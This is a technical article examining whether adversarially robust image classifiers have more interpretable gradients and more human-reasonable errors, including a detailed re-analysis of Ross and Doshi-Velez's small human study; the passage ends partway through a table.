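# Adversarial robustness and interpretability: what human judgements of model errors show

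## The claim and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker can often make it return a wrong label by changing the picture very slightly. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained classifiers to resist such changes. Some of these classifiers also seem easier for people to understand, both in the pixels they respond to and in the mistakes they make under attack.

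Suppose an attacker alters the pixels of a handwritten 0 until a classifier that had labelled it correctly returns the label 3. A person then looks at the altered picture. If they also see a 3, the error seems reasonable because they would have made it too, but if they see a 0 with some grey speckle, it seems strange because nothing visible explains it. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017; published 2018) ran a small experiment of this kind in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* and reported that people found a defended model's errors more reasonable than an ordinary model's. They called such errors "legitimate". A legitimate misclassification is a model error that people find reasonable or would make themselves.

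### Attacks and budgets

Call the original picture $x$, a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and call the attacker's change $\delta$. The altered picture $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if the attacker chose $\delta$ on purpose so that a model misclassifies the result. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. It means little until someone says how to measure a change, and most work uses one of two measures, or norms:

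$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The l2 norm is ordinary distance and adds up the changes over the whole picture. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each picture has 3,072 values. An l2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by 0.5, which is half its range, or all of them by about 0.009 each. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale) lets the attacker change every value at once by about 0.03.

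The budget is meant to ensure that an attacked picture still looks to people like what it was, but it does this only roughly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, which defeats any classifier. Smaller budgets can also make pictures unrecognisable or change what they appear to show. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures levels off near 90%, because some of the pictures no longer match their original labels. Benchmarks therefore count as errors some answers that a person looking at the picture would accept.

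To find a damaging change, an attacker usually starts from the model's loss, $L(\theta,x,y)$. This number is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ gives little probability to the correct label $y$. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. For small changes the loss goes up by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient. Under an l-infinity budget the attacker therefore does best to move every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

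$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a one-step gradient attack that they named the fast gradient sign method. They attributed its effect to thousands of tiny input changes that all push the output in the same direction and add up to a large change. They also gave an example of an alien error. A simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, and the attack at $\varepsilon=0.25$ raised it to 99%. They remark that a person would not readily recognise the attack's pattern as having anything to do with 3s and 7s.

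The one-step attack pushes the picture away from its correct label without choosing where it lands. To turn a 0 into a 3 in particular, the attacker names a target class $t$, the wrong label that the model should give, and lowers the loss for that label:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)\big)$$

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives this targeted form. Their earlier paper, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), explains why a target is needed. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another, whereas a targeted attack can make it mistake a dog for an airplane. Targets also matter when people judge model errors, because a person may forgive a confusion of breeds whichever model makes it.

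Stronger attacks repeat the step many times with a small step size and bring the picture back within the budget after each step. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on one-step attacks. At a budget of 8/255, it correctly labelled 74.5% of one-step adversarial pictures but only 3.0% of those made by a repeated targeted attack.

### White-box attacks, transferred attacks and robust accuracy

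In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and uses them to compute its gradient. In a transferred attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on another model, and it often works on the target too. Mądry and colleagues tested both on a defended CIFAR-10 model that labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a seven-step white-box attack, to 64.2% when the same kind of attack was built on an independently trained copy with the same defence, and to 86.0% when it was built on a copy with no defence.

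For anyone who shows such pictures to people, the source model matters most, because the perturbation comes from its gradient. A picture made by attacking an undefended model carries that model's pattern, whichever classifier receives it afterwards.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each picture within the budget. Testing with a weak attack overstates robust accuracy, as the fall from 74.5% to 3.0% shows, so researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models this way. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the l-infinity 8/255 category has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the best undefended model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. *Adversarial robustness does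 not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses four strong defended models on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, and the best of them has a clean accuracy of 79.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.3%.

A robust model is one whose predictions mostly stay the same under attacks within a stated budget. The best CIFAR-10 model still gets about a quarter of the test pictures wrong under such attacks, and an attacker who exceeds the budget can force many more errors, so there are plenty of mistakes to show to people.

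### Two defences

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify attacked pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The trainer looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average, which is the outer minimum. In practice, the trainer runs a repeated gradient attack on each batch of pictures and updates the model on the results.

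Gradient regularisation never shows the model an attacked picture. It adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient, with a number $\lambda$ that sets how much the penalty counts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Drucker and Le Cun proposed the idea in 1992 under the name "double backpropagation" to help networks generalise to new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez later used it as a defence against adversarial attacks. They reasoned that an attacker can achieve little with small changes to the input if those changes barely affect the model's loss.

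The penalty acts on the gradient directly, while the adversarial training objective has no gradient term. Any improvement in gradients is therefore more surprising in adversarially trained models than in models trained with the penalty. "Adversarial training" also refers to different methods. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained their comparison model on one-step attacks and found its gradients only slightly more interpretable. This result is weak evidence about the models that later researchers, following Mądry and colleagues, trained on multi-step attacks.

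### Gradients as explanations

The input gradient can also be used to explain a prediction. A saliency map is a picture of how much each pixel matters to a prediction, and the simplest one displays the input gradient. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) defines the saliency map as the gradient of the score for the predicted class, while other researchers use the gradient of the loss. For undefended models, the map usually looks like static. When people can recognise features of the class in it, such as the outline of a dog, researchers call the gradients perceptually aligned.

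Ross and Doshi-Velez noticed that people explaining a model and people attacking it both used its gradient. To get a cleaner picture, those explaining the model had begun to smooth the gradient by averaging it over many nearby inputs. Ross and Doshi-Velez objected that this may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels, which attackers exploit. They preferred to change the model until its raw gradient was smooth.

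Their objection depends on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, the standard terms supplied by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reaches its prediction. The gradient of an undefended model looks like static, so it is not very plausible, but it may accurately show how the model responds to tiny changes in its input.

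Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a classifier's output. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should exclude human judgements of an explanation's quality, because those judgements measure plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, whose fluent explanations of their own answers can persuade people while leaving out the computations that produced the answers.

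The rule applies to studies of saliency maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students viewed maps from ordinary and adversarially trained models and said whether they agreed that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification. Both ratings measure plausibility, because a student cannot tell from the map whether the model relies on the highlighted pixels.

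### Three separate claims

People who say that robust models are "more interpretable" may mean any of the following:

- The gradient claim: robust models have input gradients that look more meaningful to people than those of undefended models.
- The error claim: when an attacker forces a robust model into an error, people are more likely to find that error legitimate.
- The common-cause claim: robust models have better-looking gradients and fairer-looking errors for one and the same reason.

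The literature often treats these claims as one. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*, treat recognisable gradients and recognisable perturbations as a single phenomenon, and note that it is often called "interpretability". The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) lists both human-aligned representations and human-recognisable adversarial examples as benefits of robust models. Within the gradient claim, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) infers interpretability from other properties. It describes the saliency maps of adversarially trained models as "sparse, perceptually aligned, and hence more interpretable", and then measures sparsity, meaning how few pixels carry most of the gradient, but people can still find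 a sparse map puzzling.

Etmann and colleagues are more careful about their own measure, which scores how closely the saliency map lines up with the input picture. A missing stroke is much of what distinguishes a handwritten 3 from an 8, and the map may correctly mark it as important. They warn, however, that the black background has the value zero, so it adds nothing to the score even in those places.

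Evidence for the gradient claim is not evidence for the error claim. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to one picture, and a forced error may lie far from that picture, where the gradient is different. The one-step attack also keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so it changes a pixel that is barely visible on the saliency map by as much as the brightest one. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, observed that claims about robust vision models and human perception rested mostly on visualisations, and that an in-depth study with human subjects was still missing.

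Errors that look reasonable to people also don't prove anything about gradients. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), people said whether they agreed with the wrong labels given to attacked photographs, and they could often find the labelled object in the picture. One network labelled a jeep with a red cross on it as an ambulance. The content of the photograph made that error look reasonable without any defence.

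The other two claims could both be true without the common-cause claim being true, because a defence changes many things in a network at once, and one change could make the gradients recognisable while another shapes the errors. Researchers also disagree about the direction of influence. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) calls robustness a by-product of interpretability, since people rely on features they can interpret and small perturbations do not mislead them. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* argues that robustness leads to interpretability, since training on attacks should give a model some of people's insensitivity to small changes. Training a model only to have recognisable gradients could help test these accounts. If interpretability produces robustness, the model should become harder to attack, but it need not if the influence runs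 solely from robustness to interpretability.

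## The 2018 study in which people judged a defended model's errors

The claim that people find a defended model's errors more reasonable comes from a pilot experiment with 11 subjects. Ross and Doshi-Velez attacked three classifiers, showed people the altered pictures without the original labels, and counted how often people chose the same wrong label as the model. People agreed most often with the errors of the gradient-regularised model. But the samples were small, and the attacks may have changed the pictures more for that model than for the other two.

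### The three classifiers

All three classifiers were small convolutional networks with the same architecture and differed only in training. One was undefended, one was trained with gradient regularisation, and one was trained with defensive distillation. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained them on MNIST, which contains 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and on Street View House Numbers (SVHN), which contains photographs of house numbers that they converted to greyscale.

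*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced defensive distillation. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Distillation divides the scores by a number $T$, called the temperature:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The trainer first trains a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, which pulls its output probabilities closer together, and records the probabilities it gives for each training picture. A new network then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. Ordinary distillation compresses a large network into a smaller one, but here both networks are the same size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the aim is to make the final network more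 confident. After training, the trainer sets the temperature back to 1. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained with $T=50$.

Returning to $T=1$ stops simple attacks. Suppose the network has learned at $T=50$ to favour the correct class over another by about 148 to 1. The gap between the two logits must then be 250, because $e^{250/50}=e^5\approx148$. At $T=1$ the same gap gives odds of $e^{250}$, which is more than $10^{108}$ to 1. The loss for the correct label is then so close to zero that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. When Ross and Doshi-Velez ran the one-step gradient attack on a distilled MNIST model, it left most of the pictures unchanged.

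Attackers can easily get around this protection. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the logits back down inside the attack and made two other minor changes. Their attack made the model give their chosen label to 96.4% of MNIST pictures, while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposes a repaired version and acknowledges that attackers can evade the original. According to *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019), distillation cannot stop targeted attacks at all, and both attacks in the human study were targeted. The distilled model is a useful comparison because it shows how people judge the errors of a model whose defence mostly doesn't work.

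### How the attacks changed the digits

For MNIST, Ross and Doshi-Velez used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each class's output $F_j$ changes with each pixel value $x_i$. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels and ten possible classes, so the table has 7,840 entries. To turn a 0 into a 3, the attacker repeats these steps:

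1. Compute the Jacobian for the current picture.
2. For every pair of pixels, work out what brightening both would do to the output for 3 and to the combined output for all other digits. Keep the pair only if the output for 3 would rise and the combined output for the others would fall.
3. Pick the pair for which the product of these two effects is largest, and change both pixels by a fixed amount. Papernot and colleagues added 1, which makes a pixel fully white.
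4. Stop if the model now answers 3, if the number of changed pixels has reached a limit, or if no pixels remain to change.

For a target class $t$, let $a_i$ be the rate at which the target's output changes with pixel $i$, and let $b_i$ be the same rate for all the other outputs added together. The attacker scores a pair of pixels $p$ and $q$ as

$$(a_p+a_q)\times|b_p+b_q|$$

Papernot and colleagues work with pairs of pixels because very few single pixels pass the test in step 2. In their example, one pixel has an effect of 5 on the target and 0.1 on the other classes, and it fails because the other classes rise slightly. Another has effects of −0.5 and −6, and it fails because the target falls slightly. Together their effects are 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair passes.

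On an undefended network, this attack reached its target 97.1% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784. Papernot and colleagues wanted people to still see the original digit. But when they started from a blank image, four of the ten targets (0, 2, 3 and 5) were clearly recognisable. So this attack can produce a readable digit even on an undefended model.

For SVHN, Ross and Doshi-Velez used the repeated form of the targeted gradient attack, which changes every pixel in small steps to lower the loss for the target label. Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), includes the same experiment and gives the number of steps as 10. The gradient attack spreads small changes over the whole picture, while the Jacobian attack makes large changes to a limited set of pixels.

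It's hard to tell how much the gradient attack could change a picture in total. The version in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* clips the picture back to the budget after every step, but Ross and Doshi-Velez don't mention clipping. Their illustrations of the attack use 15 steps at $\varepsilon=0.1$. With clipping, a pixel could move by at most 0.1 in total. If each step was 0.1 and there was no clipping, it could move by 1.5, more than the distance from black to white on a scale from 0 to 1.

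### Why accuracy was a poor measure

Ross and Doshi-Velez first compared the models' accuracy under one-step attacks. The regularised models were more accurate than the others on pictures made by attacking a different model, especially at large attack budgets. Pictures made by attacking a regularised model fooled all the models about equally well, possibly because the pictures had started to look like other digits, which would make any good classifier change its answer.

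Accuracy can't detect this, because it counts every answer other than the original label as an error, even when anyone looking at the altered image would give the same answer. In the Jacobian attack, if there is no limit on the number of changed pixels, the attacker also continues until the model gives the target label, so accuracy drops to zero however good the defence is. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw that many of the regularised model's altered digits resembled their targets more than their originals, and ran the pilot to find out whether other people agreed.

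### What the subjects did

Each of the 11 subjects looked at 30 pictures, one for every combination of an original digit (0 to 9) and a model. Some were MNIST pictures altered with the Jacobian attack, and the rest were SVHN pictures altered with the gradient attack. For each original digit, Ross and Doshi-Velez took the first five test pictures and altered each one targeting each of the nine other digits, then drew at random from the resulting 45 candidates. They used only pictures on which the attack had succeeded, meaning that the model had assigned the target label.

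The subjects didn't know the original label. They typed the two labels they thought a reasonable classifier would be most likely to give, with the more plausible one first, or N/A if no label seemed plausible. Ross and Doshi-Velez counted a person as fooled if the first answer was the attacker's target. They counted the model's mistake as reasonable if either answer was the target or if the person entered N/A.

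In a second part, the subjects compared three grids of altered MNIST digits, one for each model. Each row started from one digit, and each column had a different target. The subjects wrote comments on the differences between the grids and then discussed them as a group.

### What they found

The "fooled" and "reasonable" columns show the published percentages. The last column is the difference between them, which is the percentage of mistakes that counted as reasonable even though the person's first answer was not the target. Ross and Doshi-Velez published no counts, so the number of judgements is reconstructed from the percentages.

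| Data and attack | Model | Judgements (reconstructed) | Person fooled | Mistake reasonable | Reasonable, person not fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Jacobian | Undefended | 50 | 2.0% | 26.0% | 24% |
| MNIST, Jacobian | Distilled | 51 | 0.0% | 23.5% | 24% |
| MNIST, Jacobian | Regularised | 55 | 16.4% | 41.8% | 25% |
| SVHN, gradient | Undefended | 60 | 40.0% | 63.3% | 23% |
| SVHN, gradient | Distilled | 59 | 1.7% | 25.4% | 24% |
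| SVHN, gradient | Regularised | 54 | 46.3% | 81.5% | 35% |

The regularised model has the highest rates on both datasets, but on MNIST people's first answer matched the model's for only 16.4% of its pictures. For the rest, they gave another answer or N/A. Ross and Doshi-Velez write in their introduction that adversarial examples made on regularised models "fool humans as well", which overstates the MNIST result.

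On MNIST, nearly all of the regularised model's advantage comes from pictures that fooled people outright. Without those pictures, about a quarter of each model's mistakes count as reasonable. Some of these are weak evidence that the picture looks like its target. A person who reads the original digit correctly and then types a random second answer will name the target one time in nine. An N/A also counts as reasonable. That is defensible, since no answer is clearly wrong when the picture shows no clear digit, but an N/A may only mean that the attack ruined the picture. On SVHN, the regularised model leads by about 12 points in the last column. Ross and Doshi-Velez don't report second choices and N/As separately, so that lead could come from plausible digits or from unreadable ones.

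On SVHN, people were fooled by 40.0% of the undefended model's pictures but only 1.7% of the distilled model's, so this defence removed almost all the errors that people shared. The gap is surprising and much larger than any between the regularised and undefended models, but Ross and Doshi-Velez don't explain it.

The written comments on the MNIST grids were more one-sided than the percentages. Every subject who wrote a comment described a marked difference between the regularised model's pictures and the rest, and few saw any difference between the undefended and distilled models. One subject said in the discussion that the changes to the regularised model's pictures felt "more intentional". Others noticed that some digits changed convincingly into certain other digits, while other changes seemed inherently harder. But the grid layout also showed which digit each picture was supposed to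 become, and people may recognise a digit more easily when they expect it.

### How firm the numbers are

The counts are reconstructed from the percentages and the study's design, in which eleven subjects each saw ten pictures per model, giving 110 judgements per model. For the undefended model, 2.0% and 26.0% are 1 and 13 out of 50, and 40.0% and 63.3% are 24 and 38 out of 60, so the two groups total 110. The distilled model's percentages fit groups of 51 and 59, which also total 110. The regularised model's fit groups of 55 and 54, one short of 110. Other counts could produce some of the same percentages, but these match the design closely.

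With these counts, it is possible to compute approximate 95% confidence intervals for the regularised model's lead over the undefended model:

- MNIST, person fooled (9 of 55 against 1 of 50): a lead of 14 points, with an interval from 4 to 25.
- SVHN, person fooled (25 of 54 against 24 of 60): a lead of 6 points, with an interval from −12 to 24.
- MNIST, mistake reasonable (23 of 55 against 13 of 50): a lead of 16 points, with an interval from −2 to 34.
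- SVHN, mistake reasonable (44 of 54 against 38 of 60): a lead of 18 points, with an interval from 2 to 34.

The intervals may understate the uncertainty because they treat the judgements as independent, which they weren't. Each person gave about five answers for each model on each dataset, and all the pictures of a digit came from the same five originals. This matters less for comparing the models, because every subject saw pictures from all three, and a lenient subject would tend to raise all the rates together. Still, the MNIST result for fooled people depends on only nine answers, and two or three people could have given most of them.

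Ross and Doshi-Velez report p-values only for the difference in unreasonable mistakes between the undefended and regularised models. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal. The values are 0.07 for MNIST and 0.08 for SVHN, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Ross and Doshi-Velez don't name their test, and a plain comparison of the reconstructed proportions gives about 0.09 and 0.03. They may have used a test that allowed for repeated answers from the same person, or the reconstruction may be slightly off. Either way, the evidence that people find the regularised model's mistakes more reasonable is suggestive at best.

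### Other explanations for the difference

A larger sample would not show whether the attacks changed each model's pictures by the same amount. Ross explains in the thesis that a regularised model has smaller gradients, so an attacker needs larger changes to change its answer. The Jacobian attack continues until it succeeds, so it probably altered more pixels in the regularised model's pictures. People might then have seen more 3s because the attack had made those pictures look more like 3s.

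In the MNIST grids that Ross and Doshi-Velez print, the attacker could change up to 25% of the pixels. That is 196 pixels, about six times as many as Papernot and colleagues needed on average against an undefended network, and enough to draw new strokes. Ross and Doshi-Velez don't report how many pixels the attack changed for each model. A fairer test would keep attacking the undefended model until its pictures had as many changed pixels as the regularised model's. If those pictures still looked like speckled 0s, the amount of change could not explain the difference.

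The SVHN attack comes closer to such a test because it ran for the same number of steps on every model's pictures. On SVHN, the regularised model fooled people only slightly more often than the undefended one, although its lead in reasonable mistakes was about as large as on MNIST. This suggests that the amount of change explains at least part of the MNIST result. The attack and the kind of picture also differed between the two datasets, so the comparison can't show how large that part is.

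The shorter training used for the human study may also have put the regularised model at a disadvantage. In the main experiments, Ross and Doshi-Velez trained on 15,000 batches of 256 pictures, or about 64 passes through MNIST's 60,000 training pictures. For the human study they trained for only four passes, at a higher learning rate. They say this made the undefended models more robust, because robustness tends to fall as training goes on. A fully trained undefended model might have made stranger errors, which might have widened the gap between it and the regularised model.

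They also changed the regulariser. Their main experiments penalised the gradient of the ordinary loss, which depends on the correct label. The human study penalised the gradient of

$$H\left(\tfrac{1}{K},\hat y\right)=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \hat y_k$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. This quantity measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal, whatever the correct answer is, and the penalty keeps it from changing quickly as the pixels change. In their own comparison, this version gave slightly lower accuracy under attack than the ordinary one and sometimes made training unstable. So the people in the study judged a different regularised model from the one in the paper's main robustness results.

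### The missing comparison with adversarial training

The subjects saw no pictures from an adversarially trained model. Ross and Doshi-Velez nevertheless wrote that their results "strongly suggest" that adversarial training does not make models more interpretable, though they admitted that a larger study would have to check this. They based this conclusion on gradient pictures, which they judged by eye, and made no quantitative claims about them. Later researchers, who trained models on multi-step attacks, did find recognisable gradients and changes.

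Ross and Doshi-Velez published the paper in February 2018 at AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference, with the same abstract as the preprint. Ross's thesis followed in May with the same table and p-values but a more cautious discussion. In the paper, they had written that gradient regularisation increases robustness at least as much as adversarial training. In the thesis, Ross ranks gradient regularisation slightly ahead of adversarial training on one-step attacks transferred from undefended models, but behind it when the attacker has access to the model itself. Ross also writes that "the conclusion that we would *like* to reach" is that regularised models are right for better reasons, and that testing this would take a larger and more rigorous human study with adversarial training and other attacks. But Ross still lists among the thesis's findings that adversarial training does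 not make a model's errors more interpretable to people.

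## How a defence changes the input gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained their comparison model on one-step attacks and saw little improvement in its gradients. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks on multi-step gradient attacks and saw a large improvement. When they displayed the gradient of the loss as a picture, it looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks it followed the edges of the object and other features that people notice in a photograph.

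Tsipras and colleagues found this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet whose animal classes they had merged into a few broad ones, such as dog, cat and bird. Their l-infinity training budgets ranged from 0.005 on the ImageNet photographs to 0.3 on MNIST. They rescaled the gradient values and clipped the extremes for display, but did nothing else to make the gradients clearer. However, the evidence consists of example pictures that nobody scored or rated, and the researchers call these experiments exploratory.

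They attribute the effect to the model learning to ignore changes within a small budget. People barely notice these changes, so the model should end up closer to human vision. This is a reason to expect smaller gradients, but we can't predict from it what they will look like, because the training discourages sensitivity to small changes in every direction, including those that would sharpen the outline of a dog.

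### Why training on attacks penalises the gradient

The adversarial training objective contains no gradient term, but one appears when the budget is small. Write $g=\nabla_x L$ for the input gradient, so that a small change $\delta$ raises the loss by roughly $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$. Under an l-infinity budget, the fast gradient sign method makes this sum as large as possible, and pixel $i$ adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to it. Under an l2 budget, the best choice is a step of length $\varepsilon$ straight along the gradient, which adds $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's length. The worst loss within the budget is therefore

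$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_1 \qquad\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_2$$

where $\|g\|_1=\sum_i|g_i|$ is the l1 norm. In general, the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the most that a change of size 1 can add to the sum:

$$\|g\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le1}\sum_i\delta_i g_i$$

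Minimising the worst-case loss also shrinks the input gradient, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the training attacks. The dual is the l1 norm for l-infinity attacks and the l2 norm for l2 attacks.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues use this result to connect the two families of defence. Averaging the loss on each clean picture with the loss on its attacked version gives the penalty a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. Mądry and colleagues train only on attacked pictures, so the weight is $\varepsilon$. The gradient regularisation of Ross and Doshi-Velez is closest to training on l2 attacks, but they square the gradient norm, so their penalty puts more weight on pictures with large gradients.

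A small example shows how much the choice of norm matters. Suppose two linear classifiers each score a 100-pixel picture by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding up the results. One gives a single pixel a weight of 4 and the rest a weight of 0. The other gives all 100 pixels a weight of 0.4. Suppose also that both give this picture a score of $s=2$ in favour of the correct label, and that the loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, which is 0.127 before any attack. The attacker has a budget of 0.025, or about 6/255.

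| | Weight on one pixel | Weight on all pixels |
|---|---|---|
| l2 norm of the weights | 4 | 4 |
| l1 norm of the weights | 4 | 40 |
| Score after an l2 attack | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Score after an l-infinity attack | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Loss after the l-infinity attack, estimated from the gradient | 0.139 | 0.246 |
| Loss after the l-infinity attack, exact | 0.139 | 0.313 |

Training on l2 attacks favours neither classifier, but training on l-infinity attacks favours the one that relies on a single pixel. An l-infinity attacker can change every pixel at once, and the other classifier responds to all of them.

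The last two rows also show that the approximation is almost perfect when the attack barely changes the score and much too low when the attack halves it. A lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that the error is of order $\varepsilon^2$, so halving a small budget cuts the error to about a quarter. For deep networks, the approximation's accuracy depends on whether real budgets are small enough. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, rather than because they are too nonlinear or overfit their training data. If so, the approximation should work well, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found in experiments that the gradient accounted for most of the damage.

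They also show why an undefended network starts out with a large l1 norm. Programmers usually set a neuron's initial weights to a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. If a neuron takes every pixel value as input, its absolute weights add up to roughly $d\times1/\sqrt d=\sqrt d$. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, that is about 55, and four times as many values would double it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth for most common deep networks before training, and found that it persists after training unless the regularisation is strong. Longer training added the last few points of test accuracy but enlarged the gradients considerably. The gradient norms also differed markedly between training and test pictures, so a penalty that works on the training set may do less on new pictures.

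The derivation suggests that a gradient penalty alone should produce much of the robustness that adversarial training does. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) trained a Swin Transformer on unaltered ImageNet photographs, without any attacks, and penalised the l1 norm of the gradient. The network reached 92% of the robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained model, and its accuracy on clean photographs was slightly better. Training used 60% as much compute as adversarial training with three-step attacks. Shrinking the gradient therefore seems to be most of what robustness requires, at least for this network.

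### Which pixels keep their weight

The size of the penalty doesn't determine which parts of the gradient shrink. For linear classifiers, it is possible to work this out exactly. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, write the label as $y=+1$ or $-1$ and show that the worst-case loss under an l-infinity attack is

$$\ell\Big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

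where $w$ is the list of weights and $\ell$ is a function that rises with its argument. They then follow what one training step does to a weight on average. Call $a_i$ the strength of pixel $i$, meaning the average of $y\,x_i$ after shifting the pixel's values so that its averages for the two classes lie equally far on either side of zero. If a weight already points the right way, its average change in a training step is at most a positive number times $a_i-\varepsilon$. With a budget of 0.1, a pixel of strength 0.05 therefore loses weight, while a pixel of strength 0.3 can go on gaining it.

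The proof assumes that the pixel is independent of the others given the label. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph violate this assumption, so the result is at best a guide to real images.

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial dataset that illustrates the same point. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many others are each shifted so slightly towards the correct label that they are almost useless alone, but their average predicts the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can move each weak feature by twice that shift makes them all favour the wrong label, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses their average drops below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the one strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguished handwritten 5s from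 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none.

In a linear classifier the weights are the gradient, so sparse weights mean a sparse saliency map. Deep networks have no such direct link. Chalasani and colleagues used integrated gradients rather than the raw gradient to explain their models' outputs. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline picture to the actual one, then multiply it by the difference between the two. They measured the sparsity of these explanations with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a few pixels carry most of the total attribution. For comparison, they trained other models without attacks, penalising the l1 norm of the weights directly.

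| Data | Type of model | Rise in Gini index, adversarial training | Rise in Gini index, l1 penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deep network | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Deep network | 0.06 | 0.008 |
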